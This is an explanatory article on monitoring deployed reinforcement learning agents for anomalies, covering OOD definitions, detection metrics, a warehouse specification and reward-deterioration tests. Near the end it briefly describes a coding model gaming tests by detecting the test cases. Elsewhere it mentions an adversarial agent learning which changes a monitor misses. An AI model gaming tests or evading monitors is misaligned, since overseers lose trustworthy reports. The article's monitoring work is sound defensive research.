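# Anomaly detection for deployed reinforcement learning agents: modelling normal behaviour, working without rewards, and responding to alarms

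## The deployed agent and the monitor that watches it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system to make a sequence of decisions. The system, called the agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that earn higher scores. Engineers apply it in robotics, driving and industrial control. Once training ends and the agent is deployed, it eventually encounters something that was absent from its training, such as a worn brake, a new floor covering or a lagging sensor. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats such encounters as inevitable, since nobody can perfectly control the conditions of a real workplace, and warns that they make a robot's behaviour unreliable and hard to predict. Anomaly detection for deployed agents compares what is happening to the agent now with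 records of what normally happens, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

A separate line of research uses RL to find anomalies in other data. *Toward Deep Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2020) trains an agent to search a dataset. The agent picks one of two actions for each record and earns reward in proportion to the anomalies it finds. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) applies an agent to measurements from the computing services behind connected cars. When a deployed agent is itself monitored, it does some other job, such as driving, and a separate monitor checks whether conditions are still normal for it.

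### The training loop and the frozen policy

Picture a warehouse with 200 robots that carry goods from shelves to packing stations. Each robot makes ten decisions a second and 20 delivery runs a day, so the fleet makes 4,000 runs a day. (The warehouse is invented. Take a run to last five minutes, or 3,000 decisions.)

Every tenth of a second, the robot goes through the same loop. Its software reads the current state (position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle). A learned rule called the policy maps this observation to an action, such as a speed for each wheel. The robot carries out the action, and a new state follows. The old state, the action and the new state make up one transition. During training, each step also produces a reward, perhaps plus 100 for a delivery, minus 50 for a collision and a small penalty for every second on the way. One complete run of the task, here one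 delivery, is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Training searches for a policy with a high average return.

Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step $t$ becomes $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the rule $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ for an agent that looks about $T$ steps ahead, so a factor of 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds when each step lasts a tenth of a second. By the same rule, a robot that has to take account of the end of a 3,000-step run needs a factor of about 0.9997.

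The standard mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. Its one strong assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. How the robot got there makes no difference. Leaving the rewards aside, the probability of a whole run $\tau$ then splits into a chain of factors:

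$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $\pi$ is the policy and $p_S$ is the environment's transition rule.

Real robots rarely have access to the full state. Murphy calls the more general case a partially observable MDP, in which the environment has a hidden state and the agent receives only a noisy or incomplete observation of it. For example, one camera image of a door may match many places in a building. In the warehouse, the weight inside a sealed box and the wear on a bearing affect how the robot moves but may not appear in any sensor reading. A monitor with the same sensors cannot observe these things directly either, so it has to infer them from how the robot moves.

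During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters using observations, actions and rewards. Freezing the policy stops this adjustment, and deploying it puts it in control of real machines. A frozen policy still responds to its inputs, but its parameters stay the same until engineers install a new version. This makes monitoring easier. Because $\pi$ in the formula above is now fixed, if runs begin to differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is a change in where runs start, how the world responds or what the sensors report. If the agent kept learning, that could also change the runs, and the monitor would have to distinguish the effects of learning from signs of a problem.

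### Why an agent differs from an image classifier

Most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs developed around image classifiers, whose labels have no influence on which image comes next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that an agent's policy, by contrast, helps to generate its own future inputs, because every action alters the state that follows.

So one mistake can lead to more. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that could come from the warehouse. Someone has moved a shelf, and the agent drives over it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. Only the shelf's position was abnormal at the start. The agent caused the later problems itself, and its training had not prepared it for any of them.

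Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how badly mistakes can compound in imitation learning, a neighbouring field in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visited. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, a run of $T$ steps would contain about $T\epsilon$ of them. In a closed loop, the number can reach $T^2\epsilon$, because a single mistake may carry the program into states that the expert never visited. For a 3,000-step run and one mistake in 100,000 decisions, that is up to 90 mistakes instead of 0.03.

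Quadratic growth is the worst case, although some problems do reach it. Growth is roughly linear if a few good steps can undo a mistake and if the error rate is measured in states that the copy's own actions lead to. An RL agent typically practises on the consequences of its own actions, so the quadratic figure is probably too pessimistic under ordinary conditions. That practice protects the robot less once the warehouse has changed, because its errors now lead to places where it never practised.

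All this makes early alarms more valuable and later ones harder to interpret. An alarm a minute after the collision with the shelf may be caused by the spilled goods, and an engineer who looks only at that moment will look for the wrong fault.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs normal data, meaning runs recorded under conditions that the operator has declared normal. The warehouse might log two weeks of deliveries under the frozen policy. A detector fitted to those runs then gives each new step or run an anomaly score, which is higher the less normal the step or run looks. An alarm rule uses the scores to determine whether to raise an alarm. In response to an alarm, the robot may continue at lower speed, switch to a simpler fallback controller, halt, or pass the decision to a person.

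The simplest alarm rule is a threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which concerns robot policies that act on camera images and language instructions, defines the alarm time as $T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$. This is the first step $t$ at which the score $s$ of the run so far exceeds the threshold $\delta$, or infinity if it never does.

Detectors can be simple. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes one for programs that play Atari games or scale computing services. It computes how often each kind of object moves, appears or vanishes, and how each number in the observations changes, over windows of 500 steps. It stores the ranges of these statistics over normal episodes, discards any that don't hold in a second set of normal episodes, and raises an alarm when a deployed program goes outside one of the remaining ranges. The full version also tracks a count of successes,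 and it missed 3% of 295 failures in the game Seaquest and 12% of 34 in Kangaroo. Without the success count, it missed 6% and 24%. Using fewer normal episodes mainly caused more false alarms, as one would expect, because the stored ranges then cover less of the ordinary variation.

Like anomaly detectors typically do, this one responds to change whether or not the program is failing. An anomaly is roughly a condition outside those declared normal, and Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous. For example, a robot on a freshly cleaned floor may be in an anomalous condition and still deliver its goods perfectly well.

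The response to an alarm needs as much planning as the detector. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review monitoring from a safety engineering perspective in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They start from the operational design domain, the written statement of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Safety guarantees no longer hold outside this domain, and detection is used to establish that the system has left it. They expect a deployment plan to specify the immediate action for each alert, how to assess the alert's severity, and how to correct the fault.

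### Three measures and a small example

Suppose the warehouse tests a detector on nine recorded runs and notes the highest anomaly score in each. The five normal runs score 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7. In the other four, a technician has made one wheel drag, and these score 5, 6, 8 and 9.

With the threshold at 4.5, all four faulty runs and one of the five normal runs raise an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but also two of the four correct detections.

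The false alarm rate depends heavily on whether one counts steps or runs. If the normal run that reached 7 was above the lower threshold for one of its 3,000 steps, then one normal step in 15,000 raised a false alarm. That per-step rate sounds excellent, but the per-run rate for the same detector and data means about 800 false alarms a day if the whole fleet is running normally. Anyone who quotes a false alarm rate should say whether it is per step or per run.

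Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm. If the wheel begins to drag at step 1,200 and the score first passes the threshold at step 1,260, the delay is 60 steps, or six seconds. Average delays need some care because researchers treat missed anomalies differently. Mittag and colleagues record a miss as if the alarm had come at the last step of the run, which lengthens the average. *Progress Probes $P^2$* averages the time of the alarm itself, and only over failed runs in which the monitor fired, so a monitor that misses the hard cases can still have an early average alarm time.

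AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the four faulty runs with each of the five normal ones gives 20 pairs. The faulty run scores higher in 18 of them; the exceptions are the faulty runs at 5 and 6 against the normal run at 7. The AUROC is therefore 18/20, or 0.9. This measures how well the detector ranks cases, but it doesn't determine where to put the threshold or how long the alarm will take.

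### Where the subject was set out

Detectors for RL agents existed before 2022, but in a five-page paper for a conference track on speculative ideas, Müller and colleagues asked what the task should be. They complained that most existing work consisted of "traditional AD [anomaly detection] problems in disguise", in which RL merely supplied the data for ordinary pattern recognition.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), one of the papers Müller and colleagues criticised, describes a detector tested on Atari games. The detector measures how far the internal activations of the agent's network lie from their normal values, one observation at a time. The anomalies were observations with random noise, observations with small perturbations designed to mislead the network, and observations from a different environment.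 Another study had turned the images upside down. Müller and colleagues objected that an off-the-shelf vision model could very likely spot such pictures, and that the methods ignored the order in which observations arrive. These detectors can still be useful, since cameras do fail in real warehouses, but success at finding an upside-down picture is weak evidence that a detector will find a dragging wheel.

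They then listed six practical requirements for future work:

1. Enough normal data must be available to model normality, because normal runs are cheap to collect while anomalous ones are scarce, expensive or impossible to obtain.
2. Anomalies should be rooted in the environment and vary over time, as when road workers occasionally appear on a route, instead of being noise that a researcher adds to the inputs.
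3. The monitor should work without rewards during deployment, since scoring each action often requires human supervision or costly equipment.
4. Designers must choose whether to train the detector together with the agent or afterwards, and whether it may use the inside of the agent's network or only the observable states and actions.
5. The detector should produce few false alarms and few misses, and should need as few steps as possible to recognise an anomaly.
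6. A suitable response strategy must exist for the situations that the detector flags.

Later results support the complaint about easy anomalies. Mittag and colleagues took one frozen policy for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. For noisy, missing or shuffled sensor readings, the best detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. For late readings, the best reached 0.697. The hardest anomaly changed how the craft moved only on steps when the policy fired the main engine, and the best detector reached 0.636. The study used one simulated task, one policy and 20 test runs per anomaly, so these figures will not transfer directly to a warehouse, but the ordering is more likely to. A robot that skids only when it brakes poses the same problem as the engine case, because each state can look plausible on its own and the fault shows in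 what follows one particular action.

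## Deciding what counts as an anomaly

Before engineers can fit a detector to normal runs, somebody has to decide which runs are normal. For a warehouse robot, it might be unclear whether to count a box 5 kg heavier than any in its training, repainted walls, or a visitor in a usually empty aisle as normal. A written anomaly specification settles such cases by listing the conditions that count as normal, the changes the monitor should report (with a size for each), and the changes it should ignore.

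For an image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal, an eleventh kind is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it has no label. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that an RL agent has no such list of labels, and that many different policies can be equally good. Researchers have therefore proposed separate definitions for RL, but they classify some ordinary events differently.

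### Four definitions

Müller and colleagues start from the context, meaning all the conditions that shape the task, such as the load, the floor and the lighting. A block contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts $\mathcal{C}$, the states, the actions, and a function that gives each context $c$ its own transition rule and its own observations. They chose this formalism partly because it allows the context to change in the middle of a run, and a safety monitor has to detect such a change within a few steps, before the next episode.

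They split the contexts into two sets that don't overlap and leave nothing out:

$$C_{\text{normal}} \cap C_{\text{anomalous}} = \varnothing, \qquad C_{\text{anomalous}} = \mathcal{C} \setminus C_{\text{normal}}$$

The task is then to find a density $p$ such that

$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for all } (c, c') \in C_{\text{normal}} \times C_{\text{anomalous}}$$

This condition requires every normal context to have a higher value than every anomalous one. It can fail if $p(c)$ measures how often a context occurs. If the warehouse holds a fire drill once a month and a wheel works loose twice a month, the loose wheel is more common, yet the operator would call the drill normal and the wheel anomalous. So $p$ has to follow the operator's division between normal and anomalous contexts, which the mathematics doesn't determine. The available data also cover only part of the normal set (two weeks of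 logs from March contain no August heat), and the detector has to infer the context from what it observes.

The 2023 definition by Haider and colleagues is narrower. It uses the MDP on which the agent trained, $M_A$, and a perturbation $\Gamma$ that turns it into a different MDP. Data from $M_A$ are in-distribution and data from $\Gamma(M_A)$ are OOD, but only if $\Gamma$ shifts the transition function, for example by changing the physics or introducing a new kind of object. Sensor noise doesn't qualify because it hides part of the state without changing the dynamics.

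They then describe two extremes. After a minor perturbation, $\Gamma(M_A) \approx M_A$, the policy should perform as before, and the detector can't be expected to raise an alarm. After a severe one, $\Gamma(M_A) \neq M_A$, the policy should perform worse and the detector should raise an alarm. In their four simulated control tasks, the minor disturbances reduced the agent's reward by at most 1% on average. They concede that two extremes may be too simple. Many practical problems fall in between, such as a slightly slippery floor or a slightly heavy box, and for these the writer of a specification has to choose a numerical threshold.

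*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) also counts sensor faults as anomalies. It distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function. The difference can be slight. In the paper's test environments, the same kind of noise creates a sensory anomaly when it is added to the observation after the robot moves, and a semantic anomaly when it is added to the state before the robot moves. Noise in the state directly changes where the robot goes, whereas noise in the observation changes only the reading until the policy acts on it.

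Neither class covers an agent that wanders into an unfamiliar part of an unchanged world. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, call this state-based OOD execution, and they contrast it with environment-based OOD execution, in which the transition function itself differs from training. To catch both, they look for improbable transitions. If the policy $\pi$ takes the agent from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$, the transition is OOD when

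$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_{\text{train}}(\cdot \mid s_1, \pi(s_1))}[s] \neq s_2\right) > \delta$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the transition rule during training and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Roughly, $s_2$ must not differ from the outcome that training would lead one to expect. They prefer this to a direct comparison of the training and deployment rules, because such a comparison would accept a state whose consequences had been unpredictable all along.

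Comparing each outcome with the average can make ordinary randomness count as out-of-distribution (OOD). If a parcel tips left or right with equal probability, the average outcome is an upright parcel, which never happens, and both normal outcomes differ from it. Continuous sensor readings also almost never equal the average exactly, so in practice the detector uses the size of the error. Judging transitions one at a time can also miss disturbances that, as Nasvytis and colleagues warn, are slight at every step but do significant damage over a long period.

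### Where the fault enters

Someone writing a specification also needs to know which part of the robot's loop has changed, since that determines what to record and how to reproduce the fault in a test. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of the loop into five factors:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

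A shift occurs when at least one of the rules behind the following factors changes: the state $s$ (a separate source of change only at the start of an episode), the observation $o$, the action $a$ that the system executes, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. A change in the data alone isn't enough. For example, obstacles that always move one cell per step produce different observations at every step without any shift, but a shift occurs if they begin to move two cells per step or move at random.

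The warehouse cases fit this scheme as follows.

| Case | Where it enters | Kind of anomaly | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged camera | Observation | Sensory | The errors are related from one image to the next |
| Delayed observation | Observation | Sensory | Every reading is genuine, but old |
| Stuck wheel | Between command and movement | Semantic, if the log holds commands | The log may not show what the wheel did |
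| Heavier load | Next state | Semantic | No sensor may measure the weight |
| Slow wear | Next state, gradually | Semantic | There is no obvious first step |
| Person in the aisle | Starting scene or next state | Often semantic; possibly normal | It depends on whether training included people |
| Adversary | Any factor | Either or both | An attacker can choose changes that look normal |

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that dust on a camera lens causes a series of systematic errors, whereas the usual noise tests add independent random ones. A specification that described a dusty lens only as "noise" would probably lead to tests of the wrong fault.

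Simulating a sensor delay needs similar care. Mittag and colleagues replaced each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier, and ten steps would be one second in the warehouse. They altered a recording made while the policy flew the spacecraft with correct readings. A robot with a delayed sensor would steer by the old readings, so the fault would change its movement as well as its observations. To reproduce that, the engineers have to delay the sensor during a live run.

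A stuck wheel falls under a different factor depending on what the software records as the action. Wibowo and colleagues treat the executed action as part of the policy's implementation, along with the effects of hardware and reduced numerical precision. If the log contains only the command, the same fault looks like a change in how the world responds. The benchmark by Mittag and colleagues records both the commanded and the executed action. Doing the same in the warehouse is sensible wherever the wheels have their own speed sensors.

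The same benchmark simulates slow wear by increasing the disturbance over 200 steps, or 20 seconds of warehouse time. A real bearing may take months to wear out. If engineers refit the detector to recent runs every few weeks, each refit can count slightly more wear as normal, so the detector may never raise an alarm. Comparing the robot with a fixed reference, such as its stopping distance on the day it entered service, avoids this.

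Whether a person in the aisle is an anomaly depends on what the agent encountered in training. A pedestrian is normal if the agent trained around people walking about. If it trained only around shelves and other robots, a pedestrian is a new kind of object that moves in new ways, even though the distance sensor registers it as just another obstacle.

Adversaries are the hardest case to classify. Müller and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can edit the agent's observations directly and use access to its network to compute the most harmful change. But they suggest that another RL agent could one day be the source of anomalies. Such an agent could learn which changes go unnoticed, so a list of accidental faults wouldn't cover it. The specification has to state what access an attacker might have.

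Two changes can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left only 30% of the time and the camera mirrors the picture. The camera still shows "left" in 70% of starts, so the starting observations look the same as before. A monitor can detect the fault once the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way, but it may never do so if it receives only the camera images and not the actions.

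### Rare events, new paint and wrong goals

A rare event that the agent trained for is a useful test of the definitions. Suppose a blocked aisle forces a robot to reverse for 30 metres, and training in simulation included this many times. The transition rule and the sensors are unchanged, so the event is normal for Haider and colleagues and for Nasvytis and colleagues. It is also normal for Müller and colleagues if the operator has declared it so. It is less clear whether it is normal for Prashant and colleagues, who count a state as OOD when the agent met it too seldom in training, and whose detector relies on how often it has seen similar transitions. If the long reversal happens in one run out of 10,000, the fleet meets it every two and a half days, but two weeks of logs contain only five or six examples. The specification should list such events by name, so that engineers can stage extra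 ones for the normal data.

The definitions differ more over new wall paint. In Müller and colleagues' definition, each context has its own observations, so unfamiliar paint makes an unfamiliar context unless the operator has declared wall colour irrelevant. Nasvytis and colleagues count the new paint as a sensory anomaly. Haider and colleagues' 2023 definition excludes it because the robot moves exactly as before. For Prashant and colleagues, the paint creates an unfamiliar state if the state is a pixel image, but not if it is a list of positions and speeds. No single definition is correct, so the operator has to decide whether new paint is worth reporting.

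None of the four definitions handles an agent that pursues the wrong goal in a familiar scene. If the packing station always stood beside a green lamp in training, the policy may have learned to drive to the lamp. When someone moves the lamp, the agent may drive skilfully to the wrong place. Müller and colleagues mention this danger, that an agent outside its training conditions may keep its abilities but follow the wrong objective. A monitor could at least detect that the lamp had moved. But if the reward never penalised rough handling, the robot may break fragile goods every day in familiar scenes, with predictable movements, and its normal data would contain the same rough handling.

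One could monitor the decisions themselves. *Detecting Anomalous Agent Decision Sequences Based on Offline Imitation Learning* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning from normal runs how good each action is and how actions follow one another, and looking for behaviour that departs from this. This could help if the normal runs come from someone with the right goal, such as a careful human driver. If they come from the robot that breaks the goods, its faulty habits become the standard. The specification therefore needs a separate check of results, such as a weekly count of damaged parcels.

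### When robustness hides the change

Training an agent to cope with variety can hide differences from the monitor. A common method, domain randomisation, trains the agent in many versions of the environment, with different colours, lighting or friction, until it stops reacting to differences that don't matter for the task. Other methods group states that lead to similar rewards and dynamics. Either approach may teach the agent's network to discard information. If the network maps two scenes to identical internal activations, any detector that reads only those activations must give both scenes the same score, however different they look to a person.

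Müller and colleagues call this the generalisation-detection dilemma. They imagine an autonomous car whose only goal is to drive along a highway from one place to another. The landscape is irrelevant to that goal, so the car might ignore the first signs of a forest fire. A separate anomaly detector could detect them and report them to the operator. It wouldn't need to identify the fire as a fire, but for the same reason it might also report an unusual billboard, and a person would have to tell the two apart.

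An agent that adapts to every new situation after deployment raises a related problem, because each situation soon stops being unfamiliar to it, whether or not adapting was wise. Müller and colleagues suggest that an anomaly score could help decide whether the agent should keep adapting.

Their answer to the dilemma, offered as a conjecture, is an agent that acts sensibly when the observations or dynamics are new, while the system detects the novelty and informs someone. They left open whether methods that improve generalisation make detection worse. The simplest way to build such a system is probably to give the detector its own inputs, such as the raw camera image and the wheel speeds, so that it doesn't depend on which information the policy has learned to keep. That detector will react to every poster unless its normal data include many posters. Its data therefore also need the variety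 that the agent learned to ignore, but only where the operator has declared that variety irrelevant.

Under the severity rule in Haider and colleagues' 2023 paper, by contrast, whether a heavier box should raise an alarm depends on the policy. A box that ruins one policy's deliveries is a severe perturbation for that policy, but it may barely affect a more robust one, in which case it is a minor perturbation and no alarm is expected. This suits an operator who wants alarms only when performance suffers, but it suits a maintenance team less well, because overloading may damage the motors long before deliveries begin to fail. Under the cope-and-report approach, the robot delivers the box and still alerts the team.

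### Unfamiliar and dangerous

In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues examine what a detector of unfamiliar situations contributes to safety. They distinguish three causes of an unknown event: the environment has changed since training, the agent never explored some part of it, or the agent learned badly from situations it did meet. Engineers could in principle find problems of the last two kinds in the training environment, before deployment, which would leave fewer for the monitor to catch.

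Their strictest definition treats everything that training didn't contain as unknown. It is attractive for safety, because engineers have already observed the agent's behaviour in every situation that remains. Taken literally, though, it would stop a warehouse robot almost at once, since continuous sensor readings hardly ever repeat exactly. To relax it, one has to say in what respect two situations are similar, and they list seven possibilities:

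1. Single states are similar if the distance between their numbers is small.
2. Whole runs are similar if their states and actions stay close together step by step. A run of the same shape in another part of the building then counts as less similar than a nearby run of a different shape.
3. Two processes are similar if a model of the training process also predicts what happens now.
4. Two environments may share the same basic process and differ only in context, such as the friction of the floor.
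5. Two scenes may have the same meaning, for example because both contain a forklift, although their pixels differ. Haider and colleagues know of no universal measure for this.
6. Two states are similar if they lead to similar future rewards, which a deployed system usually cannot observe.
7. Two situations are similar if the task is the same. A robot arm that throws boxes has a different task from one that picks them up, even on the same table.

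A detector built on one of these notions finds only certain kinds of anomaly, so the specification should state which notion it uses. For example, a detector that scores single states may classify a robot with an overweight box as normal, while one that models how the robot responds to its actions is more likely to detect the problem.

None of the seven indicates how dangerous a condition is. Haider and colleagues describe risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Task success is an imperfect guide to danger too. In their tests with a much heavier box, a simulated arm completed 82 of 100 runs but had dangerous drops in 30, so at least 12 runs with dangerous drops still counted as successes. The specification should therefore record separately whether a condition is unfamiliar and how urgently someone must deal with it.

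### A specification for the robots

Haider and colleagues recommend starting the design process by defining the operational design domain (the robots' intended working conditions). The next steps are to describe how unknown events might arise, and then to choose the detector, the threshold and the fallback. For the warehouse, the first two steps might produce the following table. All the limits are invented, and a real operator would derive them from braking tests and a hazard analysis.

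| Condition | Normal | Report, not urgent | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Up to 30 kg | Over 30 and up to 40 kg | Over 40 kg |
| Age of sensor readings | Up to 0.1 s | Over 0.1 and up to 0.3 s | Over 0.3 s |
| Camera image | Any wall colour, posters, usual lighting | A mark that stays in the same place for a minute | No usable image |
| Stopping distance, against first day of service | Up to 10% longer | Over 10% and up to 25% longer | Over 25% longer, or a wheel that ignores commands |
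| People | Staff at marked crossings | Anyone elsewhere, more than 3 m away | Anyone elsewhere, within 3 m |

The limits are physical quantities, even where the robot cannot measure them in service. A technician can therefore create each condition, by loading a box with 35 kg or delaying the sensor by 0.2 seconds, and know whether it counts as an anomaly before running the detector. The operator should also fix the sizes of the faults before seeing any detector's results, to avoid choosing faults that a preferred detector happens to find. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies Mittag and colleagues' benchmark to six environments, likewise assesses the severity of its faults without reference to the detectors.

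A few written rules complete the specification:

- The normal data must include every condition in the "Normal" column, with staged examples of fire drills, long reversals and other rare events.
- The log must contain the observations, the commanded actions, the measured wheel speeds and the time of each reading.
- Nobody may refit the detector to newer runs without first repeating the stopping test against the original reference.
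- The warehouse team counts damaged and misdelivered parcels every week, because the monitor may not notice a robot that pursues the wrong goal.
- The monitor covers objects that an intruder places in an aisle. The security team is responsible for attacks through the network.
- A condition that appears nowhere in the table counts as "Report, not urgent" until a named engineer has classified it, unless the robot has already lost control or come too close to a person.

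## Working without rewards after deployment

The warehouse specification relies on people for one measurement, the weekly count of damaged and misdelivered parcels. Nobody needed this count during training, because every step produced a reward and every run a return. After deployment, rewards and returns are usually unavailable. A detector can still show that a robot's situation has become unusual, but the operator can no longer look up whether the robot is doing worse because of it.

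### Why the numbers stop

Many rewards are easy to compute in simulation. The simulator tracks the exact position of every box and the force of every contact, so it can subtract 50 points when the robot collides with something. After deployment, the robot may have no sensor that can distinguish a scrape along a shelf from a bump in the concrete.

Other rewards need a person or an instrument to provide them. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that waters plants. The homeowner could praise each correct watering, but is sometimes away. A moisture sensor in every pot would do the same job, but may cost more than it is worth. Such gaps often follow a pattern. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) notes that instruments may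 cover only part of a site and that supervisors may never be available in the evening. If nobody supervises a warehouse at night, the logged rewards cover only the day shift.

Some rewards arrive too late. If customers report broken goods two weeks after delivery, the fleet has made another 56,000 runs by then. Others are missing because a frozen policy doesn't use them, so engineers leave the code that computes them out of the deployed software. Checking for this is worth doing before building anything more complex, because restoring a few lines of code may bring back the time penalty and the delivery bonus, even if it doesn't bring back the collision penalty.

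Language models trained with RL lose their rewards in a similar way. Training tasks typically come with a way to check the reply, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem, automatic tests for a programming exercise, or another model that grades the reply. A user who wants help with a contract or a fault in unusual software has no known answer or tests to check the reply against. The developer could still run the grading model on these conversations, but nobody would have checked how well it grades replies to such requests.

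### A missing reward and a wrong one

Suppose the robot earns its 100 points when a scanner at the packing station reads the parcel's label. If the scanner loses power, no reward is recorded. If the scanner works but the parcel is crushed, the log shows 100 points for a bad delivery, because the reward depends only on the label being read.

Wrong rewards are harder to notice than missing ones, and an anomaly can increase the recorded reward. When a bump sensor fails, for example, the deductions for collisions stop and the recorded return goes up, so a test for falling rewards raises no alarm. A coding model can also earn full marks with a program that detects the test cases and returns the expected answers. In both cases, collecting more of the same rewards won't help, and the team needs an independent measurement, such as a person inspecting the agent's work.

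A complete and correct reward can make a fault obvious. Suppose 95% of deliveries normally succeed, and a fault reduces this to 85%. If the team knew the outcomes of all 4,000 daily runs, it would expect about 200 failures on a normal day and about 600 on a bad one. The standard deviation on a normal day is about 14 if runs fail independently, so the team wouldn't need a statistical test to notice the fault. Without outcomes, the team has only the anomaly score, which may not rise at all. The team would also be short of rewards for retraining the policy after an alarm.

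### Testing whether rewards have fallen

Some systems still receive rewards after deployment. Müller and colleagues left this case out of their research programme, partly because comparing rewards statistically already gives good results when performance is the only concern. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) describes one such method, which requires a frozen policy and tests whether recent rewards are lower than those in a reference set of recorded episodes.

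Comparing average returns would be the obvious approach, but it wastes information, because the rewards within an episode are neither independent nor equally noisy. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the correlations between rewards lasted for hundreds of steps. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat an episode of $T$ steps as a single list $X$ of $T$ rewards. From the reference episodes they estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how strongly the rewards at each pair of steps vary together. The test uses the weighted sum

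$$s(X) = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and it raises an alarm when $s$ falls below a threshold. If the steps were independent, this would amount to dividing each reward by its variance, so that noisy steps count for less.

A run with only two parts shows why this helps. In the first part, along an empty aisle, the reward has a standard deviation of 1 from run to run. In the second, among the busy packing stations, it has a standard deviation of 10. A fault lowers both by one point. The plain total falls by 2 against a standard deviation of about 10, which is easy to overlook. The weighted sum uses weights of 1 and 0.01, so it falls by 1.01 against a standard deviation of about 1. The gain is

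$$G^2 = \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma\,\mathbf{1})}{T^2}$$

which comes to about 25 here. The plain total would need roughly 25 times as many runs to show the same drop equally clearly. $G^2$ is never below 1.

If the rewards follow a normal distribution and the fault lowers the reward by the same amount at every step, no test with the same false alarm probability detects the fault more often than this one. Real faults may affect only part of an episode, so Greenberg and Mannor also propose a variant that adds up only the worst steps after the weighting. In their experiments, it used the worst 90%.

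The monitor repeats its test many times per episode, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. To control the total, the method draws whole episodes at random from the reference set, which preserves the correlations inside them. It joins them into an artificial sequence, runs every test along it, and records the most extreme result. After repeating this many times, it sets the threshold so that 5% of these normal sequences would raise an alarm. In the trials, the false alarm rate was close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. One warehouse robot takes two and a half days to complete 50 runs, so with a separate monitor on each of the 200 robots, the same setting would produce about four false alarms a day.

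Greenberg and Mannor ran trials on three simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, keeping a pendulum upright, and making a humanoid walk without falling. They ran 100 test sequences for each change to a task, such as stronger gravity, a different mass or a larger penalty for motor effort. Their tests detected the larger penalty every time, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average missed it in the pendulum task even when the penalty had tripled.

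The motor charge changes only the reward. The frozen policy acts exactly as before, so a detector that uses only states and actions cannot detect the change. In the warehouse, a rise in the price of electricity or in the cost of a late parcel would also change only the reward.

The weighting can also mislead. With a shorter pendulum, rewards fell at some heavily weighted steps, and the test could raise an alarm even though the total reward had risen. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the basic weighted test failed. Greenberg and Mannor got the best overall results by running the variant for partial faults alongside the plain average and Hotelling's test, a standard test for changes in several means at once.

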